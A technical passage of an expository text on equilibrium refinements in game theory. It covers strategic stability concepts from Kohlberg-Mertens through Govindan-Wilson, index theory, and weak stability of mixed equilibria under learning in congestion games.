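Hyperstable sets satisfy invariance because their definition refers to every equivalent form of the game. Both hyperstable and fully stable sets also satisfy backward induction. The argument restricts a player with $k$ pure strategies to the polyhedron whose corners assign them probabilities proportional to $1,\varepsilon,\varepsilon^2,\dots,\varepsilon^{k-1}$, in every possible order. A player who maximizes over this polyhedron gives a better strategy at least $1/\varepsilon$ times the probability of a worse one, which is Myerson's condition for an $\varepsilon$-proper profile. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the polyhedron fills the simplex, so a fully stable set must contain a proper equilibrium. Backward induction follows because every proper equilibrium of a table leads to the same outcome as a sequential equilibrium in any tree with that table.

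Where both fall short is admissibility, since both can include equilibria in weakly dominated strategies. Van Damme gives this example:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 5, 5 | 4, 0 |
| C | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

B weakly dominates C, and (B,L) is the only equilibrium in undominated strategies. But full stability allows the chance of a mistake to depend on the intended strategy. Suppose that a row player who aims for B slips to A more often than one who aims for C. Each slip lowers the row player's payoff by 4 when the column player plays L. If the column player trembles to R rarely enough, aiming for C becomes better, and the only equilibrium of the perturbed game is near (C,L). Every fully stable set must therefore include (C,L), and so must every hyperstable set.

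KM-stable sets avoid this problem because their trembles do not depend on what the player intends. Each equilibrium in the set is a limit of equilibria of trembled games, in which a dominated strategy is strictly worse than the strategy that dominates it. KM-stable sets also satisfy invariance, and each contains a KM-stable set of any game obtained by deleting a dominated strategy or a strategy that is not a best reply to any equilibrium in the set. In the earlier game, the outside option is therefore not KM-stable for either value of $x$, and the only KM-stable set is {(M,L)}. If M is a likelier tremble than B, the column player strictly prefers L, and no equilibrium remains in which the row player intends T.

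The drawback is that KM-stable sets need not be connected or consistent with backward induction. The KM-stable set in the indifference game already consisted of two separate points. The exit game also has a two-point KM-stable set. If the row player trembles to M more than to B, the column player prefers R, and $y$ falls to $\tfrac14$. There the row player is indifferent between T and B and can add just enough B to make the column player indifferent again. If the row player trembles to B more than to M, $y$ rises to $\tfrac34$. The KM-stable set consists of these two extremes, with the row player choosing T in both. It excludes the only sequential equilibrium of the obvious game tree, which has $y=\tfrac12$.

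This does little harm in the exit game, because the row player leaves in any case. The harm is greater in a three-player game that Kohlberg and Mertens credit to Faruk Gul. Player 3 can take an outside option, which pays 2 to player 3 and nothing to the others, or enter a game in which all three simultaneously choose $a$ or $b$. In that game, players 1 and 2 each get 3 if both match player 3, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Player 3 gets 5 if players 1 and 2 choose differently, 1 if both mismatch player 3 and 0 if both match.

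In the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, player 3 enters, everyone randomizes half and half, and player 3 expects 2.75, which is better than the outside option. In two other equilibria, player 3 stays out because players 1 and 2 would both choose $a$, or both choose $b$, and entering would then bring player 3 at most 1. Suppose player 3 enters by mistake and then chooses $a$ with probability $q$. Both choosing $a$ is a strict equilibrium for players 1 and 2 if $3q>1$, and both choosing $b$ is one if $3(1-q)>1$. At least one of these inequalities always holds, so at least one of the two equilibria survives any given tremble, but neither survives all of them. The two together therefore form a KM-stable set, which omits the subgame perfect equilibrium and predicts a different outcome. The subgame perfect equilibrium also survives every tremble and forms a KM-stable set of its own, so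 both predictions are consistent with the definition.

This is hard to reconcile with the abstract of the 1986 paper, where Kohlberg and Mertens say they define a concept that satisfies backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance together. They are more cautious in the body of the paper. As van Damme recounts, stability seemed to them the "right" concept, but they found that it violated connectedness and backward induction, and hoped that a modified definition would fix both problems. De Stefano Grigis (2015), in *Essays on Nash Equilibrium Refinements*, a thesis that Mertens supervised, concludes that they succeeded in ruling out every single-equilibrium solution, but that none of the sets they defined met their own standard. Hillas proposed a repair in 1990, and Mertens, in work published from 1989 on, found a definition that satisfies all the requirements.

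## Which equilibria survive changes in strategies and payoffs

The games that caused Kohlberg and Mertens difficulty have ties in their payoff tables. Such ties are rare in general, and in almost every table all the Nash equilibria are KM-stable. But tables that come from game trees usually have ties built in, and most of the work since 1986 concerns those tables.

### Tables with random payoffs

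The straightening map of the previous section encodes a game and one of its equilibria as a table of numbers $z$, and sending $z$ back to its game gives a map from the space of games to itself. This map is smooth except at kinks, where a player has an unused strategy that does as well as the used ones. By Sard's theorem, the points where the map is smooth but its Jacobian is singular map to a set of games of measure zero. The kinks also map to a set of measure zero. Outside these two sets, every equilibrium of a game is regular and isolated, meaning that no other equilibrium lies close to it. A game's equilibria form a closed and bounded set, so if all of them are isolated, there are only finitely many. Wilson and Harsanyi also showed that their number is odd.

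A regular equilibrium survives every small payoff change, shifting only slightly. Trembles amount to payoff changes, so it survives those too. A set with one member cannot contain a smaller robust set, so in a generic table, where every equilibrium is regular, each equilibrium is a KM-stable set by itself. In 1985, Kojima, Okada and Shindoh called an equilibrium strongly stable if every nearby game has exactly one equilibrium near it, and that equilibrium varies continuously with the payoffs. Regular equilibria have this property.

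Perfect and proper equilibrium also exclude no Nash equilibria in generic games. A regular equilibrium survives payoff changes in every equivalent form of the game, as explained below, so it is fully stable by itself. Since a fully stable set must contain a proper equilibrium, the regular equilibrium must be proper, and therefore perfect. Du (2026) writes in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* that perfect, proper and stable equilibria "have no bite in generic normal-form games". Kohlberg and Mertens noted that their sets shrink to points in generic games, and every Nash equilibrium is one of those points.

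### Ties that come from game trees

When the row player has an outside option T worth 2 to each player, and $x=1.5$, the game tree has five end points, one for T and one for each combination of M or B with L or R, so ten payoffs describe it. The payoff table has six cells and twelve payoffs. Because T ends the game before the column player moves, the two cells in the top row must contain the same payoffs, and tables with that property have measure zero among all tables of this size. The theorem about random tables therefore does not apply to games with this tree.

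The tie creates a continuum of equilibria. When the row player chooses T, the column player's choice does not affect either player's payoff, so T is an equilibrium choice as long as M earns no more than 2. M earns $3y+1.5(1-y)$, which is at most 2 when $y\le\tfrac13$. The equilibria are therefore (M,L) and the segment where the row player chooses T and $0\le y\le\tfrac13$. If we give the column player a small bonus at (T,R), then (T,R) becomes a strict equilibrium. If we put the bonus at (T,L) instead, L becomes the better reply to T, and no equilibrium remains near the segment.

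For a fixed game tree, "generic" payoffs are end-point payoffs outside an exceptional set. A game with generic payoffs has finitely many equilibrium outcomes, and all equilibria in a connected component lead to the same outcome. Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, give this as a reason why components are basic to studying refinements. Choosing among outcomes means choosing among components, and some components, like the segment above, can fail to survive changes in strategies or payoffs.

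### Fully mixed equilibria and trembles

An equilibrium is fully mixed if every player uses every pure strategy with positive probability. Any such equilibrium is a KM-stable set by itself, even in a nongeneric game.

Let $p$ be a fully mixed equilibrium, and let $m>0$ be the smallest probability that any player gives to any pure strategy. Suppose player $i$ makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon_i\le m$, with $\varepsilon_i<1$, and then plays according to $\sigma_i$. Let the player intend

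$$q_i=\frac{p_i-\varepsilon_i\sigma_i}{1-\varepsilon_i}.$$

The entries of $q_i$ sum to 1, and none is negative because $\varepsilon_i\sigma_{i\gamma}\le m\le p_{i\gamma}$. A player who chooses $q_i$ actually plays $(1-\varepsilon_i)q_i+\varepsilon_i\sigma_i=p_i$. If everyone does this, each player faces opponents who play $p$ and is indifferent among all pure strategies, so $q_i$ is a best choice. Hence $q$ is an equilibrium of the trembled game, and it approaches $p$ as the trembles shrink. The set $\{p\}$ is therefore robust to every small tremble and has no smaller robust subset.

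In effect, each player cancels their own mistakes in advance. This is impossible if the tremble puts weight on a strategy that $p$ does not use, because the player would have to intend that strategy with negative probability. In the exit game, the row player leaves by choosing T, so slips to M and B determine what the column player prefers, and the row player cannot cancel them.

The proof also fails for payoff changes. Suppose every payoff in a two-by-two game is zero. Each profile with $x$ and $y$ strictly between 0 and 1 is a fully mixed equilibrium, and each is a KM-stable set by itself. If the payoff from T is raised slightly, none of these profiles remains an equilibrium.

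### Computing the index

The previous section described the index as a count of layers of the equilibrium graph, with a layer counting $-1$ if a fold has turned it over. In a two-by-two game one can calculate it by hand. Let $a=z_T-z_B$ and $b=z_L-z_R$, and let $c$ be the function that cuts a number off at $-1$ and $+1$, so that $c(a)=a$ between those limits. The formulas for recovering $p$ from $z$ then give

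$$x=\frac{1+c(a)}2,\qquad y=\frac{1+c(b)}2.$$

Write $g(y)$ for the payoff advantage of T over B and $h(x)$ for that of L over R. Since $z$ is the sum of probabilities and payoffs, an equilibrium is a point where $a=c(a)+g(y)$ and $b=c(b)+h(x)$. Away from equilibrium, the map

$$F(a,b)=\bigl(a-c(a)-g(y),\; b-c(b)-h(x)\bigr)$$

gives the bonuses for T and L that would turn the point into an equilibrium.

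The function $F$ attaches an arrow $F(a,b)$ to each point $(a,b)$ of the plane. The index of an equilibrium is the number of full anticlockwise turns the arrow makes as the point moves once anticlockwise around the equilibrium, close enough to enclose no other. Clockwise turns count as negative. At a regular equilibrium, the index equals the sign of the determinant of the Jacobian of $F$.

In the coordination game $g(y)=2y-1=c(b)$ and $h(x)=c(a)$. The equilibria lie at $(2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(0,0)$.

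| Game | Equilibrium | $F$ near it | Determinant | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | (T,L) | $(a-2,\;b-2)$ | 1 | +1 |
| Coordination | (B,R) | $(a+2,\;b+2)$ | 1 | +1 |
| Coordination | mixed | $(-b,\;-a)$ | −1 | −1 |
| Matching pennies | mixed | $(-2b,\;2a)$ | 4 | +1 |

Strict equilibria always have index $+1$, because the cut-off makes the probabilities constant nearby. *The Index +1 Principle* (McLennan, 2016) states that in a generic game each equilibrium has index $+1$ or $-1$, and the indices sum to $+1$. So there is one more equilibrium of index $+1$ than of index $-1$, which makes the total odd. A generic game with $m$ strict equilibria therefore also has at least $m-1$ others.

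Some mixed equilibria have index $+1$ even in coordination games. Du considers a game with three strategies per player and payoffs of 2 for matching and 1 for failing to match. The equilibrium that mixes all three strategies equally has index $+1$, by a determinant formula that goes back to Lloyd Shapley in 1974. Of the game's six other equilibria, the three pure ones also have index $+1$, and the three that mix two strategies have index $-1$.

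The point (B,R) in the one-prize game shows what index zero looks like. It corresponds to $a=b=-1$, exactly at the kink of the cut-off function. If we write $a=-1+\alpha$ and $b=-1+\beta$ with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ small, the first coordinate of $F$ is

$$\min(\alpha,0)-\tfrac12\max(\beta,0),$$

which is never positive. The second coordinate is the same with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exchanged. The arrow therefore always points somewhere between left and down and cannot make a full turn. Since $F$ gives the bonus that would make a point an equilibrium, no equilibrium near (B,R) is compatible with a positive bonus for T, however small.

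A component with a nonzero index, by contrast, survives any small enough change in payoffs. The index is the number of turns the arrow makes along a loop that encloses the component and no other equilibrium. The arrow is never zero on the loop, so a small enough payoff change cannot alter this number. If the changed game had no equilibrium inside the loop, one could shrink the loop to a point without changing the number, so the index would have to be zero.

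Adding a mixed strategy to the table as a pure strategy also leaves the index unchanged. A component with nonzero index therefore survives payoff changes in every equivalent form of the game and contains a hyperstable set. Each regular equilibrium has index $+1$ or $-1$ and is hyperstable by itself in the reduced table. In the game with the outside option, (M,L) is strict and has index $+1$, so the segment with T has index 0.

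### Components with index zero

A component with index zero may still survive every tremble. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss an example from van Damme (1989) in which the row player again has an outside option worth 2, but the column player has three replies if the row player declines it.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

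The profile (M,L) is a strict equilibrium. In the other equilibria, the row player chooses T and the column player chooses C with probability between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$. These form one component, whose index is 0 because (M,L) has index $+1$ and the indices of all components sum to $+1$.

In some equilibria in this component, the column player mixes only L and C. The column player is indifferent between L and C if two thirds of the row player's departures from T go to M. If the trembles put a smaller share on M, the row player can add a little M, and is willing to when C has probability $\tfrac13$. If they put a larger share on M, the row player can add a little B, and is willing to when C has probability $\tfrac23$. So for each tremble, some equilibrium of this kind survives.

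Now suppose the column player gets a small bonus at (T,L). To keep the row player at T, the column player must still choose C at least a third of the time, so C must be a best reply. For C to do as well as L despite the bonus, the row player must choose B with positive probability. For C to do as well as R, the row player must choose M as well. But M and B cannot both match T's payoff of 2, because C would need probability $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ at once. The whole component disappears, so it does not contain a hyperstable set.

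Van Damme used the example to argue that strategic stability misses part of the idea of forward induction. If (M,L) is the only equilibrium of the continuation that gives the row player more than 2, then going on should signal M. Hillas and Kohlberg disagree. They argue that the row player may stay out because it is unclear whether the column player will choose L or C, and that a column player who sees the row player go on need not conclude that the row player chose M. Hyperstability excludes the outside option in this game, but it does not capture van Damme's requirement in general. Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, found that no known concept of strategic stability captures it, including hyperstable sets and the later sets of Mertens.

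By a 1953 theorem of Barrett O'Neill, a small change to a map can remove any component of fixed points with index zero. But an equilibrium component with index zero may survive every small payoff change, because changing a game's payoffs produces only some of the maps near the original. In the 2002 published version of *On forward induction and evolutionary and strategic stability*, Hauk and Hurkens gave an outside-option game with a component that has index zero and still survives all small changes to the game's own payoff table. The component is not hyperstable, because payoff changes in an equivalent form of the game can destroy it.

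The converse therefore needs a stronger condition. The main result of *Essential equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2005) is that a connected set is uniformly hyperstable exactly when it is a component with nonzero index. Ordinary hyperstability is checked separately for each equivalent form of the game, so the payoff changes that the set must survive may become smaller from one form to the next. Uniform hyperstability requires one bound on the size of these changes for all equivalent forms.

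### Repairing the 1986 definition

A repair has to keep the backward-induction equilibrium, which minimality discards in the exit game. When $y$ is plotted against how much more often the row player slips to M than to B, the equilibria form two horizontal arms, at $y=\tfrac34$ on the left and $y=\tfrac14$ on the right, joined by a vertical step at zero. The two arms alone contain an equilibrium for each tremble, so minimality discards the interior of the step, including the backward-induction equilibrium at $y=\tfrac12$.

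Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, kept the form of the 1986 definition but perturbed the best-reply correspondence instead. Equilibria are the fixed points of this correspondence, and Hillas required that every correspondence close to it have a fixed point near the solution set. This allows the trembles to depend on the profile. In the exit game, let the row player slip more often to M when $y>\tfrac12$, more often to B when $y<\tfrac12$, and equally often to both when $y=\tfrac12$. Near $y=\tfrac14$, slips to B make the column player prefer L, which raises $y$, while near $y=\tfrac34$, slips to M lower it. The only nearby fixed point is at $y=\tfrac12$, so the solution must include that equilibrium.

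The definition depends on what counts as a close correspondence, and Hillas showed that this choice is limited. The measure compares best replies at each strategy profile. A small tremble moves each reply only slightly, but even a tiny payoff change can shift the point at which a player switches strategies. Between the old and new switching points, the best reply is then a different strategy, so the change counts as large. This matters because payoff changes brought dominated strategies into hyperstable sets.

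Hillas and Kohlberg acknowledge a problem with invariance in Hillas's paper and an error in its proof of the forward-induction properties. *On the Relation Among Some Definitions of Strategic Stability* correctly proves some of the results and shows that Hillas's requirement is weaker than those in Mertens's definitions. Hillas also proposed a simpler repair, which allows a somewhat wider class of trembles. It yields backward induction without violating admissibility, but the answer can depend on whether two agents who never both move in the same play count as one player or two.

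In *Stable Equilibria* (1989, with a second part in 1991), Mertens returned to simple trembles and imposed stricter requirements on how the equilibria respond to them. His definition uses the graph of all pairs of a small tremble and an equilibrium of the game with that tremble. A Mertens-stable set consists of the equilibria that some part of this graph reaches when the tremble is zero. That part must satisfy two conditions.

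One condition is connectedness, which replaces minimality. Over completely mixed trembles, the chosen part of the graph must be connected however small the trembles become. In the exit game, it must now include the step that joins the two arms, so the solution is the whole segment from $y=\tfrac14$ to $y=\tfrac34$.

Connectedness also rules out the odd prediction in Gul's three-player game, where player 3 stays out because players 1 and 2 would both choose $a$, or both choose $b$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be their probabilities of choosing $a$. Any path from both choosing $a$ to both choosing $b$ passes through a point where $r_1+r_2=1$, and there the two players choose differently with probability at least $\tfrac12$. Entering then gives player 3 at least 2.5, more than the 2 from staying out. So no connected set of equilibria in which player 3 stays out can contain both the case where players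 1 and 2 choose $a$ and the case where they choose $b$, and each case alone fails for some trembles.

The other condition concerns the projection from the chosen part of the graph to the trembles. The 1986 definition required only that every tremble have an equilibrium above it. Mertens required the projection to be essential. In the simplest version, this means that the projection cannot be deformed into the boundary of the space of trembles while the points already above the boundary are held fixed. A cloth fastened all round the edge of a table has this property. Strips of ribbon laid side by side can also cover the table, but each strip can be pushed to the edge without moving its ends.

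Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, explain why an essential projection helps with backward induction. If the projection is essential, then under any rule that continuously assigns a tremble to each point of the chosen part of the graph, some point receives exactly the tremble at which it is an equilibrium. A suitable rule makes this point an $\varepsilon$-proper profile, so a Mertens-stable set contains a proper equilibrium. The two arms in the exit game fail this test because the rule that assigns more slips to B near $y=\tfrac14$ and more slips to M near $y=\tfrac34$ never gives a point the tremble at which it is an equilibrium.

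The simplest version still violates invariance when one adds duplicate strategies, so Mertens stated the condition using cohomology. In effect, the signed count of equilibria in the chosen part must be the same nonzero number for almost every small tremble. This resembles the index but uses trembles instead of arbitrary payoff changes. Hillas and Kohlberg judge that Mertens's definitions meet all their requirements and describe the other repairs as rough approximations to those definitions.

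A fully mixed equilibrium $p$ also passes this test. By the earlier proof, actual play can remain at $p$ under every small tremble. The chosen part of the graph then pairs each tremble with $p$, so it is a connected copy of the space of trembles and projects one-to-one onto it. Even the repaired definition therefore does not rule out the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game.

### From axioms to stable sets

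Mertens's definition meets the requirements, but quite different solutions might meet them too. Govindan and Wilson have worked on this question for two decades. Their 2006 theorem uses invariance and a strong form of backward induction based on quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme introduced in 1984. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player chooses optimally at every information set, allowing for opponents' possible mistakes, or trembles, but not for the player's own future ones. The strong form requires the solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium supported by those trembles for every way players might tremble.

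Govindan and Wilson proved that any solution meeting both conditions survives all small trembles, as the 1986 definition requires, but need not be minimal. The second condition refers to every possible tremble, so it assumes much of what the theorem concludes. In 2012 they replaced that condition for generic two-player game trees, showing that a solution concept must select Mertens-stable sets if it uses only undominated strategies, includes a quasi-perfect equilibrium, and does not change when the game is embedded in a larger one.

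The 2025 paper uses three axioms to extend the programme to games with any number of players. The first, a form of backward induction, requires each solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium. The other two require that adding irrelevant dominated strategies or irrelevant players leave the solutions unchanged. An added strategy counts as irrelevant only if it creates no new equilibria and slips to it raise no possibility for the other players that slips in the original game could not raise.

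The signalling game Beer-Quiche shows how the axioms work together. The sender is Weak with probability 0.1 and Strong with probability 0.9, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The receiver sees the breakfast and decides whether to fight. Weak prefers quiche and Strong prefers beer, but both care more about avoiding a fight, and the receiver wants to fight only Weak. In one equilibrium both types choose quiche, because the receiver would believe a beer drinker was Weak and would fight. This belief is strange, since Weak already gets its preferred breakfast without a fight and could only lose by choosing beer.

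If Weak and Strong count as separate players, backward induction alone does not exclude the belief, because nothing determines which of them is more likely to slip. Govindan and Wilson give Weak an extra strategy that randomizes equally between beer and quiche, with a slightly lower payoff. They set the receiver's payoffs after this strategy as if both Weak and Strong had randomized equally, so the strategy adds no new possibilities. In a redrawn tree, Weak first decides whether to have quiche and, if not, chooses between beer and the lottery. Weak prefers the lottery to beer because it gives quiche half the time. A receiver who sees beer must therefore consider Strong at least nine times as likely as Weak, and backs down. Strong then switches to beer, so the quiche equilibrium does not survive.

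By the general theorem, in every generic game tree, any solution that meets the three axioms contains a Mertens-stable set. Since all equilibria in the solution lead to the same outcome, Mertens's definition must allow that outcome. This is slightly weaker than the two-player result, where the solutions themselves are stable sets. Govindan and Wilson could strengthen it by requiring solutions to be as small as possible, but they reject that requirement because it has no basis in the theory of rational decisions.

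A second theorem justifies components with nonzero index in a similar way, using stronger versions of the two axioms about irrelevant additions. Suppose the row player has only the strategy T, and the column player earns 2 from either L or R. Adding a strictly dominated row, in which the column player gets $\alpha$ from L and $\beta$ from R, leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. If $\alpha=\beta$, the chance that the row player chooses the new row by mistake does not affect the column player's choice, and both versions of the axioms require the same solutions as before. If $\alpha>\beta$, any chance of that mistake makes L better than R. The stronger version still requires the old solutions, including R, and so conflicts with admissibility. Govindan and Wilson regard admissibility as fundamental, so they prefer Mertens stability.

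Govindan and Wilson also report that the index can depend on options that might seem irrelevant. In one of their games, two players have outside options in turn, and the two components of equilibria have payoffs $(3,6)$, with index $+1$, and $(4,3)$, with index 0. Adding a move for player 1 leaves both outcomes unchanged but swaps their indices. Because the larger game has more equilibria, they call the example suggestive rather than conclusive.

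The theorems cover only generic trees. When payoffs at the end points are tied, Mertens stability can allow outcomes that backward induction excludes, even in games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. In an example by Mertens, backward induction has player 1 end the game at once, with payoffs of zero, but the only stable set yields a continuum of outcomes. The definition is also hard to apply because it requires constructing the graph of equilibria over all the trembles. Govindan and Wilson call this "a forbidding task" and suggest testing a candidate with dominance arguments, forward induction and a few well-chosen trembles.

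### Hyperstability in generic trees

For payoff changes, recent work has closed much of the gap that Hauk and Hurkens exposed. In *Generic Robustness of Equilibria (2024)*, Pahl and Pimienta showed that in generic two-player game trees a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero, without needing the uniform version of hyperstability. Govindan and Wilson report that the same pair have since extended the result to any number of players. They conjecture that it does not hold for all finite games. The result makes hyperstability much easier to check, because its definition refers to infinitely many equivalent forms of a game, while the index depends only on the game itself.

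Francesc Dilmé's recent proposal does not share the emphasis on equivalent forms. He calls an outcome sequentially stable if, for all small enough trembles and payoff changes in the tree, some nearly perfect equilibrium leads to a nearby outcome. Every Mertens-stable outcome is sequentially stable, but some sequentially stable outcomes are not even KM-stable. In an example from Pahl and Pimienta, an outside option is sequentially stable when the row player decides in two steps, but not when the player has the same three choices in a single step.

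*Generic Robustness of Equilibria* also applies the index to a repeated game in which alternating between two stage equilibria survives but repeating one of them does not. To see how this can happen, suppose the players twice play the coordination game with payoffs $(3,1)$ at (T,L), $(1,3)$ at (B,R) and zero elsewhere. They observe the first round before playing the second, and each player's total payoff is the sum over both rounds.

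If the players choose (T,L) in both rounds, the column player gets 2 in total. A column player who chooses R in the first round gets 0 in that round. Playing L next could bring the total to at most 1, so that plan is never a best reply, but playing R again could bring it to 3. Once we delete the inferior plan, a row player who sees R in the first round should expect R again and answer with B, so the column player gains by deviating. KM-stable sets must withstand such deletions, so the component contains no KM-stable set. It therefore contains no hyperstable set either, and its index must be zero.

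If the players play (T,L) and then (B,R), each gets 4. A player who deviates in the first round gets 0 in that round and at most 3 in the second, however the other player responds. A player who deviates in the second round loses that round's payoff. Deviating from the path is therefore strictly worse whatever the players would do afterwards, and small payoff changes cannot reverse this. In any slightly changed game, the players can still follow the path, with their off-path choices given by an equilibrium of the game restricted to strategies that follow it. The component has index $+1$ and survives. The same argument shows that the path with (B,R) first and (T,L) second also survives.

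## Weak stability and why stable rest points of learning satisfy it

In almost every payoff table, the mixed equilibria survive trembles and payoff changes. Kleinberg and colleagues doubted them for a different reason, because a mixed equilibrium in a congestion game can leave the players far worse off than a pure one. The researchers wanted to know whether players who learn from experience ever end up in such a mixed equilibrium.

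### The cost of mixing

Suppose each of $n$ jobs chooses one of $n$ identical machines, and the cost of using a machine is the number of jobs on it. In a pure equilibrium every job has a machine to itself, and no arrangement is better. It is also an equilibrium for every job to choose a machine uniformly at random, since every machine then has the same expected cost for each job. But some jobs end up sharing a machine, and according to Tardos's lecture slides *Networks Games 2*, the busiest machine has about $\log n/\log\log n$ jobs with high probability, compared with 1 in the pure equilibrium.

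The loss is larger if the jobs share costs. Suppose each machine in use has a fixed cost $c$, split equally among its users. In a pure equilibrium, all the jobs use one machine and the total cost is $c$. If they choose at random, each machine stays empty with probability about $1/e$, so about 63 per cent of the machines are in use and the total cost is about $0.63nc$, as Tardos calculates in *Learning and Games*.

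Computer scientists measure such losses by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the cost of the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible cost. Piliouras (2010), in *A Learning Theoretic Approach To Algorithmic Game Theory*, objected that this ratio can mislead because the worst equilibria "may never arise in practice".

The usual theory of learning could not settle whether they do. A player has no regret if, in the long run, their average cost is no higher than that of the best single strategy in hindsight. Many learning rules achieve this, and multiplicative weights comes close if its steps are small. When no player has regret, the distribution of joint play over time approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over strategy profiles under which no player would gain by committing to one fixed strategy instead. Such equilibria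 can be worse than any Nash equilibrium.

In Tardos's example with the $n$ jobs and $n$ machines, $k$ random jobs all go to one random machine, and each remaining job gets a machine of its own. The expected load on a job's machine is then $1+k(k-1)/n$. If the job committed to a fixed machine instead, the expected load would be $2-1/n$, so no job gains by committing as long as $k(k-1)\le n-1$. The busiest machine can therefore carry about $\sqrt n$ jobs, which is exponentially more than $\log n/\log\log n$.

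Players can have no regret and still end up at bad outcomes. In the construction that Tardos describes, everyone follows a prearranged sequence of moves and switches to an ordinary learning rule if anyone departs from it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore had to use the details of a particular learning rule, which is why the title of their paper contrasts multiplicative updates with "generic" no-regret learning.

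### The definition and its wordings

Let $p_{-ij}$ stand for the play of everyone except players $i$ and $j$. A Nash equilibrium $p$ is weakly stable if, for any two players $i$ and $j$, any strategies $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ in $i$'s support, and any strategy $\delta$ in $j$'s support,

$$u_i(\gamma,\delta,p_{-ij})=u_i(\gamma',\delta,p_{-ij}).$$

Panageas and Piliouras state the condition in this form, with costs instead of payoffs. In any equilibrium, player $i$ is indifferent between $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ on average over $j$'s possible choices, but weak stability requires indifference against each of those choices separately.

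The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is not weakly stable. If the column player switches to L, the row player earns 2 from T and 1 from B, and is no longer indifferent between them. In the version with two jobs and two machines, once one job settles on a machine, the other job does better on the free machine. Tardos describes learning in this game as symmetry breaking, in which jobs that happen to use different machines each learn that their own machine is better, which reinforces the choice.

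Pure equilibria satisfy the definition trivially, since each player has only one strategy in the support. Any equilibrium in which only one player randomizes also satisfies it. In the exit game, where the row player leaves by choosing T while the column player mixes L and R, every equilibrium is weakly stable. If the column player switched to L, the row player would prefer M to T, but the definition compares only strategies in the player's support, and M is outside it.

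Published wordings of the definition differ on whether the strategy on which a player is fixed must be in that player's support. Panageas and Piliouras fix one randomizing player on "one of his strategies" in their verbal definition, and only their formula restricts this to strategies in the support. Tardos's slides omit the restriction. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) includes it for both two-player and many-player games.

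The restriction can change whether an equilibrium counts as weakly stable. Suppose that T and B pay each player 2 against either column, while a third row, M, pays each player 1 against L and 0 against R. Any mixture of T and B together with any mixture of L and R is an equilibrium, and the formula classifies it as weakly stable. The equilibrium would fail if we also tested the switch to M, because the column player prefers L to R against M. But a learning player quickly abandons M, which always earns less than T or B, so the column player's preference for L against M has no lasting effect.

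Weak stability excludes the random choice of machines. Suppose two randomizing jobs sometimes use the same machine. If one of them commits to that machine, the other expects a higher load there but not on any other machine, so it is no longer indifferent. Weak stability therefore allows at most one randomizing job on each machine.

With $n$ jobs and $n$ machines, weak stability leaves only pure equilibria. Suppose some jobs randomized. Each would need at least two machines that no other randomizing job uses. The other $n-1$ jobs always leave some machine with an expected load below 1, so a randomizing job's expected cost must be below 2, and no other job can use its machines. The jobs with a fixed choice then outnumber the machines left for them, so two of them must share. Either would do better on a machine that a randomizing job uses only part of the time, so this is not an equilibrium.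 Every weakly stable equilibrium therefore gives each job its own machine, and the ratio of the worst cost to the best falls from about $\log n/\log\log n$ to 1.

Tardos's slides also use "weakly stable" for a rest point of the replicator learning dynamics from which the dynamics don't push play away in any direction, which is roughly what linear stability means. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in every congestion game, a rest point that is stable in this sense also meets the payoff condition for weak stability.

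### What weak stability means for two players

With two players we can use lighter notation. Let the row player choose strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the column player choose strategy $j$ with probability $q_j$. Their payoffs are $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$. For two rows $i,i'$ and two columns $j,j'$, define

$$M_A=A_{ij}-A_{i'j}-A_{ij'}+A_{i'j'},\qquad M_B=B_{ij}-B_{i'j}-B_{ij'}+B_{i'j'}.$$

$M_A$ measures how much the row player's gain from choosing $i$ instead of $i'$ changes when the column player switches from $j'$ to $j$. $M_B$ measures the same thing with the players' roles exchanged.

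At a weakly stable equilibrium, $M_A$ and $M_B$ are both zero whenever all four strategies are in the supports. If the column player switches to $j$, the row player remains indifferent between $i$ and $i'$, so $A_{ij}=A_{i'j}$. Similarly, if the column player switches to $j'$, then $A_{ij'}=A_{i'j'}$. Subtracting the two equations gives $M_A=0$, and the same argument with the players swapped gives $M_B=0$.

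The reverse also holds at an equilibrium. If $M_A=0$ throughout the supports, the difference $A_{ij}-A_{i'j}$ is the same for every column $j$ that the column player uses. The row player is indifferent in equilibrium, so the average of this difference over those columns is zero, and therefore the difference itself is zero. An equilibrium is therefore weakly stable exactly when $M_A$ and $M_B$ are zero throughout the supports.

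### The trace argument

We first show that linear stability forces these quantities to vanish at a fully mixed equilibrium $(p,q)$. Mehta and colleagues modelled their argument for a discrete-time rule on the 2009 proof, and we use a continuous-time version of their argument.

Suppose the row player's probabilities differ from $p$ by small amounts $\xi_i$ and the column player's from $q$ by small amounts $\eta_j$. We put these into the replicator equations and drop all products of small quantities. The result is

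$$\dot\xi_i=p_i\sum_{j}\sum_{i'}p_{i'}(A_{ij}-A_{i'j})\,\eta_j,$$

$$\dot\eta_j=q_j\sum_{i}\sum_{j'}q_{j'}(B_{ij}-B_{ij'})\,\xi_i.$$

The row player's own displacement does not appear in the first equation. All the row player's strategies earn the same at the equilibrium, so moving probability among them creates no advantage for any of them. Only a change in the column player's behaviour does that. The Jacobian therefore has the form

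$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&C\\ D&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $C$ contains the coefficients of the first equation and $D$ those of the second. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so $J$ has trace zero.

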